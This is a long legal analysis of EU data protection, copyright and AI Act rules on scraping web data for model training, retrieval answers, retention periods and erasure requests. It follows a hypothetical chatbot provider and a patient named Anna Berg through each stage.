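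Safeguards such as an opt-out before collection, time limits, a published list of sources and measures against memorisation can tip the balance. The EDPB's example of a text system that would generally pass uses only freely accessible sources in which people manifestly made the content public themselves, excludes copyrighted content, and discloses its sources. The clinic article fits this example poorly because a journalist wrote it. The copyright condition is also odd if read literally, because almost everything people write is automatically protected by copyright. Perhaps the EDPB means content whose owners have reserved their rights, and the final version should say so.

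The draft also lists measures for each stage of the work:

| Stage | What the EDPB recommends | Effect on the clinic article |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Consider artificial data; set precise criteria; map the data; leave out categories such as bank and location data; skip sites used mainly by minors and sites that oppose scraping | The article gets through unless the newspaper blocks crawlers |
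| During and after collection | Filter out telephone and social security numbers by their format; replace, anonymise or pseudonymise personal data | The filter removes a telephone number but not a name or a diagnosis in a sentence |
| Before training | Prefer reliable sources; record the date of collection; check random samples for accuracy | The company knows how old the statement about her health is |
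| During development | Test whether people can extract sensitive data; filter the model's answers | The chatbot should refuse to repeat the diagnosis |
| After release | Monitor answers and strengthen the filters; consider machine unlearning once it works | A later leak leads to a correction |

How long the company may keep its copies depends on both copyright law and the GDPR, and comes up again under retention periods.

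### Sensitive data and the filter that has to read it

Legitimate interest does not lift the ban on processing special category data in Article 9 of the GDPR. One exception covers data that the person has manifestly made public. It may apply if Anna Berg told the reporter about her illness and agreed to see it in print, but not if a neighbour told the reporter. A crawler cannot distinguish between these cases.

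A filter that removes such pages has to process the diagnosis to recognise it. Under the GDPR, automated reading, storage and even deletion are processing, and Article 9 contains no general exception for processing done only to remove the data. The 2026 permission for bias detection does not cover privacy filters either, because they have a different purpose.

The EDPB's solution comes from *GC and Others* (2019), in which the Court of Justice applied the ban on processing sensitive data to a search engine only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) sets out four conditions for applying that reasoning to other companies. The processing must resemble a search engine's, the company must collect sensitive data only incidentally, it must be genuinely hard to know whether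 such data are present, and the company must have robust measures to keep them out and stop them from spreading. If the company meets all four, the collection is not automatically unlawful.

This is a workable answer to the filter problem. An authority seems unlikely to punish a company for running a filter, and the greater risk is the sensitive data the filter misses. Suppose the example provider collects 2 billion pages, of which 1% contain sensitive data about an identifiable person. A filter that catches 95% of those 20 million pages leaves 1 million behind. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless pages, the company loses almost 40 million of them.

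Those losses are unlikely to affect all groups equally. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that the list of banned words used to filter C4, a large collection of web text, disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. A provider that filters strictly to comply with the GDPR may therefore end up with a model that has less information about disabled or gay people, and may have to explain this in its AI Act assessment of discrimination risks. Neither law specifies how strict the filter should be.

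### Telling people, and what critics make of the draft

Article 14 of the GDPR normally requires a company that obtains personal data from someone else to inform the people concerned, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB wants companies to justify using this exception for the dataset as a whole. It would allow the exception for 20 years of posts without direct identifiers from thousands or millions of people, but not for a closed group of 5,000 people whose names and email addresses the company holds. The example provider has Anna Berg's name but no address, and its dataset is vast, so a public notice will probably be enough.

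That notice must list sources as completely as possible. According to Sidley, good practice may also include the addresses of scraped pages in searchable form and the dates of collection. Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* adds that a company should describe the kinds of sources it leaves out and explain why.

*Regulating the irreversible* (2026), a post on the law firm Squire Patton Boggs's blog Privacy World, doubts that such notices achieve much, since hardly anyone reads them. It complains more broadly that the EDPB concedes that a company may not know what it has collected, but then sets duties that assume it does. The post also argues that an output filter should not count in the balancing test, because it hides the data without removing them from the model. That goes a little far, since much of the harm to Anna Berg would come from strangers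 learning about her illness, and a working filter prevents some of that. The post's criticism of the reliance on *GC and Others* is stronger. A search engine can remove a result for one person on request, but nobody can yet reliably remove one person's data from a trained model. This weakens the analogy on which the whole treatment of sensitive data rests.

EPIC, an American privacy organisation, criticised the draft from the other side. In its consultation comments of 30 October, it urged the EDPB to declare that companies can almost never lawfully use scraping for AI training. It also wants the guidelines to cover data brokers, who scrape for many purposes and sell the results. The draft leaves out brokers that do not train models themselves, so nobody may have applied the recommended filters before the data reach a developer. The buyer still has its own duties, but it is checking a collection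 it did not design. EPIC's argument about brokers is strong even if one rejects its view of scraping.

Robots.txt drew criticism too. *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, published by Zyte during the consultation, objects to turning the 30-year-old web standard into a legal barrier and expects "accidental monopolies". Zyte sells scraping services, so it has an interest in opposing such a barrier. Still, robots.txt records the wishes of a website's owner, which can differ from those of the people the website mentions. A social network could block every rival's crawler and train its own model on the same posts.

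### When the two laws give different answers

A licence from the newspaper would solve the copyright problem but would not change Anna Berg's position under the GDPR. A company with a good case under the GDPR for using a politician's published statements would still infringe copyright if the newspaper had reserved its rights.

The EDPB counts respect for copyright reservations in the GDPR balancing test, so a company that ignores one may weaken its case under the GDPR as well. Privacy World objects that data protection authorities cannot decide private copyright disputes, for which they lack the evidence, and that the AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for supervising whether general-purpose models comply with reservations. The objection seems right for contested cases, where the authority would need to know about licences and correspondence. It matters less if the newspaper's robots.txt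 plainly excluded the crawler and the company kept a copy from the day of collection, because anyone can read the file.

### Meta's training and the proposed Article 88bis

In the leading court decision on personal data and AI training, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on 23 May 2025 to stop Meta from training its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta had announced that spring that the training would start on 27 May, and the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia had asked the court for an urgent order against it. On a preliminary examination, the court found no breach of the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms.

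The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no less intrusive means would work as well. In the balancing test, it counted in Meta's favour that the company would use only public posts, which search engines could also find, and would remove direct identifiers such as names, email addresses and postal addresses. It also gave weight to users knowing about the plan and being able to object or make their posts private. On sensitive data about third parties, the court also drew on the search engine case and held, in effect, that the ban on processing such data applies only when the person concerned asks for removal. On the Digital Markets Act, it found that Meta would not combine data about particular users across its services, because all the data would go into one unsorted training set.

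The ruling gives the example provider only limited help. It came in urgent proceedings, and courts elsewhere need not follow it. Meta could also warn its users directly and offer them an objection form, whereas the patient in the newspaper article received no warning. The EDPB's draft does not address a company's use of its own users' data. A court could therefore approve Meta's training and reject an otherwise identical project built on scraped pages without contradicting the Cologne ruling.

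The Digital Omnibus would add an article on legitimate interest for AI to the GDPR, numbered 88c in the Commission's proposal and 88bis in the Council's text of October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, says the legal basis would remain Article 6 of the GDPR, including the right to object, but calls that basis shaky. The Council also wants the EDPB to help companies apply pseudonymisation consistently.

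According to noyb, the new article would make almost any processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, even of decades-old messages or data about people who never used the company's products. noyb dismisses the safeguards the Council added, which refer to the right to object and the duty to organise compliance, because both already apply. It adds that the change mainly helps the American companies with the largest stores of data, and that the Commission proposed it without a fundamental rights assessment.

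Supporters say the article clarifies existing law. The EDPB accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest can cover AI development, and the Cologne court reached the same conclusion. A rule in the GDPR would spare companies from arguing the point separately with each national authority. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 competitiveness report encouraged the simplification drive, said in September 2025 that legal uncertainty over web data was causing costly delays in Europe.

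The article's effect depends on whether the balancing test still applies in practice. If a company must still show that people's interests do not override its own, noyb's word "automatically" is too strong and the article adds little beyond certainty on the first condition. But if authorities and courts read the article as a presumption in the company's favour, people such as Anna Berg would have to prove why their case is special, and most would never know they had a case to make. The legislators could settle this by adding a sentence on who carries the burden of proof.

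Even the broad reading would not cover her diagnosis, because Article 88bis concerns the legal basis and does not lift the ban in Article 9. The Commission proposed a separate exception to that ban for sensitive data that remain in a training set despite efforts to avoid them. Providers would have to remove such data once found, unless this took disproportionate effort.

### The copyright policy and the public summary

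The AI Act requires the example provider to have a policy that identifies and respects reservations of rights, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Under recital 106, this should apply wherever in the world the training took place. The Act does not determine whether the company may use the clinic article. Signatories of the Code of Practice promise more specifically not to circumvent paywalls, to exclude websites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent infringers, to follow robots.txt, and to give rightholders a contact for complaints.

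The public summary of training content, by contrast, is meant to help rightholders and others exercise their rights. Cornelißen reports that the Advocate General points publishers to it as a way to check whether a developer respected their reservations. It is a weak check for a small newspaper, because the template that the Commission published in July 2025 doesn't ask for every scraped domain. It asks for the main datasets, the crawlers' names, the collection period and, for scraped content, the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. If the example provider scraped 5 million domains, it would list 500,000, and the regional newspaper could easily be among the other 4.5 million.

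The template does not require a full list of websites because of trade secrets. Recital 107 of the AI Act calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, and that takes due account of confidential business information. Developers consider their mix of sources part of what makes their models better. An exact list would also show attackers where to plant text that the next training run will collect. Rightholders object that if the summary omits most websites, most of them cannot use it to decide whether to complain. Both sides are right, and the 10% figure is a compromise between them.

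By contrast, the EDPB's draft treats a searchable list of scraped domains and page addresses as good practice. A data protection authority may therefore want more than the AI Act summary, but a provider that follows the EDPB's advice in full reveals information the AI Act allows it to protect. This is not a direct conflict, since no law forbids a company to reveal its own secrets. Publishing page addresses could also cause a privacy problem, because newspapers often put names and headlines in them. A sensible compromise would be to publish the summary and offer a search box where website owners can check whether the crawler visited their site.

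### Fetching the page again to answer a question

Chatbots increasingly answer questions about current events by searching the web, fetching some pages and passing their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation or grounding. The model doesn't need to be trained on these pages, so a newspaper that kept its articles out of the training set can still see them in an answer. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a new shared signal in robots.txt, but that signal covers only training, as Cornelißen notes.

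Most of the *Like Company* opinion concerns this use. The publisher's evidence was an article about the singer Kozsó, who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user asked Gemini to summarise it. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Gemini described a 25-metre pool and public criticism, neither of which appeared in the article.

The Advocate General considers such retrieval an online use of the article, so the press publishers' right applies. That right protects the way an article is written, but anyone may repeat the facts. According to the CJEU's summary of the opinion, a chatbot may infringe the right if it accesses the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall or an effective block on scraping. It may also infringe if its answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression to the point that the user no longer needs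 the original. If this happens systematically, the chatbot also makes the article available to the public, which is a second infringement. The chatbot's provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take credible and effective measures against it.

An answer that gives only the closing date and the residents' objections from the clinic article would not infringe copyright. One that follows the article paragraph by paragraph in slightly different words could, since the Advocate General does not accept that paraphrasing alone avoids infringement. The Advocate General thinks the Kozsó summary probably does not meet the test. The opinion does not specify which measures are adequate. Cornelißen suggests instructing the model not to quote, limiting the length of borrowed passages and comparing each answer with the original. The example provider could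 have all three measures in place by March.

Google argued that publishers who leave their articles open implicitly agree to this use. The Advocate General disagreed, partly because blocking Google's crawlers can also affect a website's place in its search results. The competition scholar Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, finds this hard to reconcile with the opinion's later claim that the right to block scraping leaves publishers in a strong bargaining position. A publisher that depends on search traffic cannot easily walk away, while a chatbot that loses one newspaper can use another. Schrepel counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source, and notes that it cites none of the competition authorities that have studied dealings between Google and the press.

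The criticism is persuasive about Google but less so about the example provider, which runs no search engine. A newspaper can block the provider's crawler and lose only the readers the chatbot would have sent. Most newspapers would still have little bargaining power on their own. The judges are deliberating, and the provider may well have to release its chatbot before they rule.

The GDPR also applies to live answers, though the EDPB's scraping draft covers only training. The further an answer moves from an article's wording, the safer it is under copyright law, but a model that rewrites freely also has more chances to invent details. Invented details about a dolphin pool are harmless, but an invented prognosis for Anna Berg could breach the GDPR's accuracy principle even if the answer infringed no copyright. For her, live retrieval has one advantage over training. It works much like a search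 engine, so if she objects, the company can stop fetching the article in response to her name without changing the model.

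## Setting retention periods for training data, logs and test records

When the chatbot goes live, the example provider's servers probably still hold a copy of the article about the rural clinic, which includes Anna Berg's name and diagnosis. They also hold transcripts of the company's safety tests, and within a month they will hold roughly 300 million conversations. Safety and liability rules give the company reasons to keep all this, while data protection and copyright law limit how long it may do so. Only some of these rules specify a number of years. The long retention periods mostly apply to documents about the model, while the strictest limits apply to its training data and users' conversations.

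### The periods in each law

| Rule | Records | Period | Date for the example provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 54 | Technical documentation, held by a non-EU provider's representative | Keep for 10 years from release | 1 March 2037 |
| Code of Practice, transparency chapter | Earlier versions of the model documentation | Keep until 10 years after release | 1 March 2037 |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safety measures | Keep for at least 10 years from release | 1 March 2037 |
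| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Information on serious incidents | Keep for at least 5 years from the incident or the documentation, whichever is later | Depends on the incident |
| Product Liability Directive, Article 16 | None named | People must sue within 3 years of learning of the harm, the defect and the company responsible | Depends on the claimant |
| Product Liability Directive, Article 17 | None named | The right to compensation ends after 10 years, or 25 for latent injury | 1 March 2037 or 1 March 2052 |
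| GDPR, Article 5 | All personal data | Delete once the purpose no longer requires them | No fixed date |
| Directive 2019/790, Article 4 | Copies made for text and data mining | Delete once mining no longer requires them | No fixed date |
| AI Act, Article 4a | Special category data used to correct bias | Delete once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is earlier | Depends on the test |

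The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep its technical documentation up to date, but doesn't say for how many years. Article 54, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, sets a ten-year period for the representative that a provider based outside the EU must appoint. The same period applies to a provider based in the EU only if it has signed the Code of Practice. The example provider is assumed to have signed.

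The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) started the ten-year retention period on the day the provider withdrew the model from the market. The final version, which the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces, starts it at release. If the example provider sold its model until 2032, the draft would have required it to keep old documentation until 2042 instead of 2037.

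The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits signatories to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. This commitment is "without prejudice to Union law applicable to such information", so the GDPR's limits still apply.

Unlike retention rules, the liability periods in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) limit how long injured people can sue and do not oblige a company to keep anything. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 to one day earlier than in the original text. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. If the company changes its chatbot in March 2029 in a way that adds a risk it did not foresee in its original assessment, people can bring claims about the new version until March 2039.

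These deadlines may not rule out later claims. EU Law Analysis (2025) sets out reasoning under which the 1985 directive's ten-year limit is invalid for people with a progressive disease who could not fully assess their harm in time, because it denies them access to a court. A claimant might try a similar argument against the 25-year limit. Injured people can also sue under national fault-based law, for instance over a company's failure to watch for problems after release, and the directive's deadlines do not apply to those claims.

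Copyright law gives a commercial developer less freedom to keep training data than it gives a university. Under Article 3 of Directive 2019/790, research organisations may keep their mining copies for scientific research, including to verify results. Article 4, on which the example provider relies, lets it keep copies only for as long as mining requires. The provider could argue that searching the training set after an accident is itself mining, since the directive defines mining broadly as automated analysis that generates information. But if any possible future search were enough, the provider could keep the copies indefinitely. The argument is stronger for a specific, scheduled analysis, such as a test for memorisation in the months after release.

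Two further retention periods in the AI Act apply only to providers of high-risk AI systems. Once the delayed rules for these systems apply, providers must keep documentation for ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*. They must also keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Neither rule covers a general-purpose model as such, or a general chatbot that nobody uses for a high-risk purpose. Graux and colleagues list logging among the duties that the AI Act and the GDPR duplicate, but most model providers have no logging duty under the AI Act.

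### What the AI Act does not require a provider to keep

Much of the apparent conflict disappears because a provider can describe its training data in the ten-year documentation and then delete the data. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* lists the details required: the data's type and origin, the number of data points, how the provider obtained, selected and filtered them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and bias. For example, the provider could record that it scraped 2 billion pages in autumn 2026, which filters it applied and how many pages each filter removed, without keeping the article that names Anna Berg.

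Similarly, for the safety tests of a model with systemic risk, the annex requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and their results, including the criteria and metrics, and of the measures for adversarial testing, but it does not require the transcripts.

The Code goes a little further and requires signatories to send the AI Office a Model Report before release, describing the model, its risks and the company's reasons for thinking them acceptable. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can later ask for "a sufficiently large number" of further samples, which matters because five are likely to miss rare behaviour. If a model behaves dangerously in one test run out of a hundred, the chance that five random samples include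 such a run is about 5%. A company that has deleted the other transcripts cannot supply more, so signatories have a good reason to keep them for a while, even though the Code states no period.

Under the Code, evaluations should also be reproducible, meaning that others can get consistent results from the same inputs, code and conditions. Providers can show this by, for example, giving the AI Office adequate evaluation data and code. This supports keeping the test questions and software, but not the training set, which is thousands of times larger and contains far more personal data.

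Retention periods are harder to set for conversations. In a recital of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of a serious incident, and that they must therefore start tracking beforehand. But the measures that follow require only a description of the chain of events, the inputs and the outputs, "redacted to the extent necessary to comply with other Union law". A provider can satisfy them without storing every chat if it has good complaint channels and hears of the incident before the logs expire.

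### Keeping data in case of litigation

Product Law Perspective (2026) advises companies to build the liability directive's time limits into their record keeping. This is sound advice for design documents and test reports, but applying it to conversations would be very hard to defend under the GDPR. The example provider's users would have 36 billion conversations in ten years. Suppose that 1,000 users sued and that each case depended on 100 conversations. The company would have stored 36 billion conversations to use 100,000 of them, or one in 360,000.

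The GDPR's exception for legal claims most naturally covers a dispute the company can already describe, such as one that began with a complaint or an accident. It is a poor fit for keeping every user's chats in case someone sues. The Court of Justice was strict about retention in a related case, *Digi* (2022), in which a Hungarian telecoms company had copied customer data into a test database after a technical fault. The Court held that the company could not keep the copy longer than it needed to run the tests and correct the errors.

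In *SCHUFA*, the Court compared a company's storage period with the one the legislature had chosen for the same data. Legislators have not chosen a period for ordinary chatbot conversations. The nearest figure is the six-month minimum for logs of high-risk systems, but it does not cap retention, and those logs record system events and need not contain whole conversations. Still, a provider that kept all its users' chats for two years would have to explain why a general chatbot needs a longer record than software that sorts job applications.

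Deleting logs can weaken a company's defence. If a claimant brings a screenshot that leaves out half of the conversation, a company that has deleted its log cannot show the rest. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a defendant that shows why it needs evidence held by the claimant can ask the court to order its disclosure. The company's own duty covers relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which suggests that routine deletion under a published schedule is not a refusal to disclose, although a claimant may still ask the court to presume a defect on other grounds. The same reasoning does not extend to deletion that starts after a complaint arrives.

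### What providers publish

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed retention periods. When a user deletes a Claude conversation, it disappears from the chat history immediately and from back-end storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* If automated safety systems flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the safety systems' scores for up to seven. Anthropic applies the same two-year and seven-year limits to its commercial products.

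Those 30 days run from the moment the user deletes the chat. For a chat the user never deletes, the company states on the page only that it keeps personal data as long as reasonably necessary. The example provider deletes every chat 30 days after it took place, which is much stricter and means that its users lose their history. In the gap between two and seven years, the text is gone, so Anthropic can still see that its system once flagged an account but can no longer check whether the system was right. A user who wanted to dispute an old flag would face the same problem.

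Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) extended retention to five years for users who let the company train on their chats, but only for new or resumed chats. The company stores those chats in "de-identified" form, a term that the GDPR does not use. The GDPR still applies if someone could reasonably work out who wrote them.

In 2025 OpenAI promised to remove deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days in ordinary circumstances. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and kept those read by human reviewers for up to three years, even if the user deleted them.

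Safety concerns have started to lengthen the shortest retention periods. Some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic stored none of their data. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required them to accept 30 days of retention if they use its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, while their terms for other models stayed the same (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic made this change even though it annoyed customers who had bought a service without retention, which suggests that it considers some record necessary to catch misuse of its strongest models. The choice of 30 days also suggests that this is enough for most of that work, because nothing obvious stopped Anthropic from requiring a longer period.

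### Ways to keep part of a record

Companies that want to keep records without the legal risks usually pseudonymise them, replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. This makes a leak less harmful, but the data remain personal data for a company that holds the key, so storage limitation still applies. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025) the Court of Justice accepted that pseudonymised data may not be personal for a recipient with no means of identifying anyone, but the example provider is not such a recipient. If it destroys the key, it can no longer find a particular claimant's conversations, which was the reason for keeping them. Even then, the content of chats often identifies their authors, as when the only vet in a small town writes about her divorce.

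Article 18 of the GDPR lets people require a company, in some cases, to restrict the processing of their data. The company may then store the data but do almost nothing else with them, apart from using them for legal claims and a few similar purposes. Anna Berg can demand this while she disputes the accuracy of her data, for example, or if she needs them for a legal claim after the company has ceased to need them. Because the right belongs to her, the company cannot restrict 2 billion pages on its own initiative to extend the time it may keep them. Article 18 is much more useful to a user who has been hurt and wants the evidence kept. The example provider could add a button that lets users ask it to preserve a conversation before the 30 days run out.

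Hashes suit the training data better. A hash function turns a text into a short code that is always the same for that text and, if the text is long, cannot be turned back into the original. If the company stores hashes of the pages it copied, it can later check whether an article supplied by a newspaper matches one of them. A hash contains none of the article's wording, so it is unlikely to count as a copy under copyright law. However, changing one character changes the whole code, so a page with a new date at the top will not match unless the company hashes short overlapping passages instead. Hashes of short items are also easy to reverse, because a computer can quickly hash all one billion nine-digit telephone numbers and look for a match. Nor can hashes show what a page contained, so they would not help an investigator who wants to know what the training data included about drug doses.

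Samples keep the content of a small part of the data. A random sample of 0.1% of the 2 billion pages would give good estimates of common features, such as the share of text in each language, but would be nearly useless for tracing a rare cause. If a dangerous mistake about a medicine appeared on 40 pages, a 0.1% sample would have about a 4% chance of including at least one of them, and a 1% sample would have a 33% chance. Each sample would also contain some personal data and copyrighted text, and keeping these would need its own justification. The smaller sample would include about 1,000 of the million sensitive pages that the company's filter missed.

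Separate archives with their own encryption and access logs are good practice for flagged chats and incident files, because they limit who can see the data and for what purpose. But moving data to an archive does not restart its retention period, and an archive without an end date still breaches the GDPR. The GDPR allows longer storage, with safeguards, for data processed solely for scientific research, and its recitals interpret research broadly enough to include privately funded work. A provider might rely on this for a defined safety study with a protocol and a closing date, but it would be hard to justify treating the whole log of a commercial chatbot as a research archive.

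### A schedule for the example provider

The company still has to set retention dates, whichever of these techniques it uses. The schedule below assumes that training ended on 31 December 2026 and the company finished its main safety tests in February 2027. "Raw training data" means material the company owns or has licensed, and "mining copies" means pages it copied under the copyright exception, such as the clinic article.

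| Record | Delete by | Reason for the date | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training data | 1 March 2028, or earlier if the licence ends | A year to correct faults and investigate early incidents | Description of sources and filters, until 1 March 2037 |
| Mining copies | 1 September 2027 | Six months for memorisation tests | Hashes and a record of each site's reservation, until 1 March 2037 |
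| Ordinary chats | 30 days after the conversation; 31 March 2027 for a chat on release day | Security and fault repair | Statistics without personal data |
| Flagged chats | 30 days if a reviewer clears them; 12 months if the reviewer confirms abuse | Recognising repeated abuse | Number and type of confirmed cases |
| Red-team transcripts | 1 March 2037; personal data in them by 1 March 2028 | Further samples for the AI Office | Redacted transcripts after March 2028 |
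| Evaluation reports | 1 March 2052 | The Code's minimum ends in 2037, but claims for latent injury can arrive until 2052 | Nothing |

The law does not set most of these retention periods. A data protection authority could find 12 months too long for flagged chats, even though Anthropic's period is twice as long, and a safety researcher could find it too short. Legally, the company must be able to justify each period, record it and apply it. It must also tell users the periods, or how it sets them, in its privacy notice. A legal hold, a duty to stop deleting records because of a lawsuit or an investigation, suspends these periods for the records it covers.

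The transcripts of red-team tests can stay so long because most contain no personal data except the testers' names, which the company can replace with codes. If a tester got the model to reveal Anna Berg's diagnosis, the company should delete her name from that transcript as soon as it has fixed the problem, without waiting for March 2028. The year's delay for other personal data covers the first two regular updates of the Model Report, which the Code requires at least every six months for a company's most capable models. Transcripts of successful tests may also contain usable instructions for a weapon, and the company needs tight access controls for those regardless of what the GDPR allows. Under the amendments that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, a company that uses real special category data to test for bias must delete the data once it has corrected the bias,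 but its records must explain why it needed them.

The deletion date for copies made for text and data mining will be the hardest to keep. A developer that trains a new model every few months can argue that it still needs the pages to train the next one, which is also mining, and this may well be a legitimate reason to keep some of them. But each training run makes new copies, so a rights reservation that a newspaper has added since the first run probably applies to the second. The developer should recheck robots.txt and the terms of use before each run, delete any pages whose rights have since been reserved, and record the new purpose and deletion date for the rest.

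Suppose that on 2 May 2028 the chatbot tells a man with multiple sclerosis to take twice the correct dose of his medicine, and he ends up in hospital. If his family complains on 20 May, the company still has the conversation and moves it to an incident file. If it completes the documentation on 14 August 2028, it must keep the file until at least 14 August 2033. The family knew of the harm and the company responsible by 20 May 2028, and perhaps of the defect too, so it would normally have to sue by 20 May 2031, when the file should still exist. If the family complains on 10 June instead, the company will have deleted the log nine days earlier, unless the safety system flagged it. The family's screenshots may then be the only record.

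Keeping ordinary chats for 90 days would have preserved this one, but the company would have been storing 900 million conversations at a time instead of 300 million. Which period is better depends on how long serious incidents usually take to surface, and a company can only learn that from its own complaints after release. It could start with 30 days, record how long each incident took to surface, and lengthen the period if the delays justify it. It could also show these records to a data protection authority as evidence.

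By May 2028 the company has also deleted its training data for this model, so nobody can look up what the model learned about the medicine. This loss matters, but less than it seems to, because tracing one answer back to particular pages among 2 billion is difficult even with all of them available. An expert would learn more by asking the same version of the model the same question a few hundred times. None of the retention periods in these laws covers the weights of a replaced model, so the example provider should decide before release how long to keep each version.

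## Answering an erasure request about a trained model

On 10 May 2027, ten weeks after the example provider releases its model, Anna Berg writes to the company. Her neighbour asked the chatbot why residents want to keep the rural clinic open, and the answer named Berg and mentioned her multiple sclerosis. She wants the company to erase both. Under the GDPR, it has one month to respond, until 10 June. If the request is complex, it can take until 10 August, provided it tells her about the extension and the reasons for it by 10 June.

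### Finding out where the answer came from

The chatbot may have read the diagnosis on a page it fetched during the conversation, the neighbour may have typed it, or the model may have memorised it. The log should show what the neighbour typed and which pages the chatbot opened. If the conversation took place on 3 May, the company will delete the log on 2 June, before its month to answer the request ends, so it has to set the log aside as soon as the request arrives.

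Even if the chatbot fetched the newspaper article, the weights may also hold the diagnosis. To check, the company can switch off web search and question the model alone. Asking "does Anna Berg have multiple sclerosis?" proves little, because models tend to agree with what a question suggests. Testers should ask open questions about both Berg and invented patients. If the model says the invented patients have multiple sclerosis too, it is guessing. Testers also have to repeat each question, because a model's answers vary. If the model reveals the diagnosis in 1% of its answers, they need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

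The weights are the least likely source in this case. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that language models reproduced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. An article on one regional website probably left no usable trace in the weights, but a story that 40 other sites copied might have.

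### Whether she has a right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives Anna Berg two good grounds for erasure. She can object to the processing, and if her objection succeeds, the company must erase her data. She can also argue that the processing was unlawful from the start, because her diagnosis is special category data and no exception covers it.

The company's best defence is Article 17(3), which protects freedom of expression and information. In *GC and Others*, the Court of Justice allowed a search engine to keep linking to sensitive data only where this was strictly necessary for internet users' freedom of information. The neighbour has a good reason to ask about the clinic but does not need a patient's name to understand why it matters, so Anna Berg would very probably win.

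The rest of the request concerns ordinary records and is routine. The company can delete her name and diagnosis from its stored copy of the article and stop fetching the article when someone asks about her. It should ask her before it edits the neighbour's conversation, because she may want the conversation as evidence. Under Article 19 it must also notify anyone to whom it disclosed her data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it had published its weights, it could not reach most of the people who had downloaded them.

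Her right extends to the weights only if they contain her personal data, and regulators have disagreed about whether weights ever do.

### Personal data in the weights

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data. Developers split text into tokens, which are often only parts of words, and training produces numbers describing how tokens relate to one another. None of these numbers refers to Anna Berg the way a customer number refers to a customer. The authority knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, but thought such attacks might take disproportionate effort. It concluded that people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model. On this view, the company has done enough once the chatbot stops repeating the diagnosis.

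Five months later, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish authority, took a different approach. It accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if the developer never meant the model to reveal them. Authorities must therefore decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting that person's data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining them through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. They may demand less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one open to the public.

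The company bears the burden of proof. If its documents do not convince the authority, the EDPB thinks the authority can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability principle. Tests against known attacks can show only that the model resists those attacks. Inaccurate data can still be personal data, so the company cannot dismiss a request because the model got the illness wrong.

The opinion does not analyse special category data, but it cites a Court of Justice ruling on the subject. Under that ruling, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies.

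Hamburg's argument concerns the form in which a model holds information, while the EDPB considers what someone can extract from it. The EDPB has the better case, because a compressed patient register contains no readable names either, and nobody would call it anonymous. But Hamburg has a practical point, since the company cannot look up Anna Berg in the weights as it could in a database.

Under the EDPB's opinion, a model designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training cannot be anonymous. Users expect a general chatbot to know who leads the government and who wrote a famous song. The example provider should therefore not claim that its model is anonymous, although the opinion does not spell out this consequence. That does not mean the weights contain anything about Anna Berg. She can demand erasure only of data about her, so the 299 attempts are worth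 making.

### Song lyrics in the weights

The Munich Regional Court considered much the same question when GEMA, a German collecting society, sued OpenAI over nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT could reproduce. On 11 November 2025 the court ruled that both the memorisation in the model and the chatbot's outputs infringed copyright, according to RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*.

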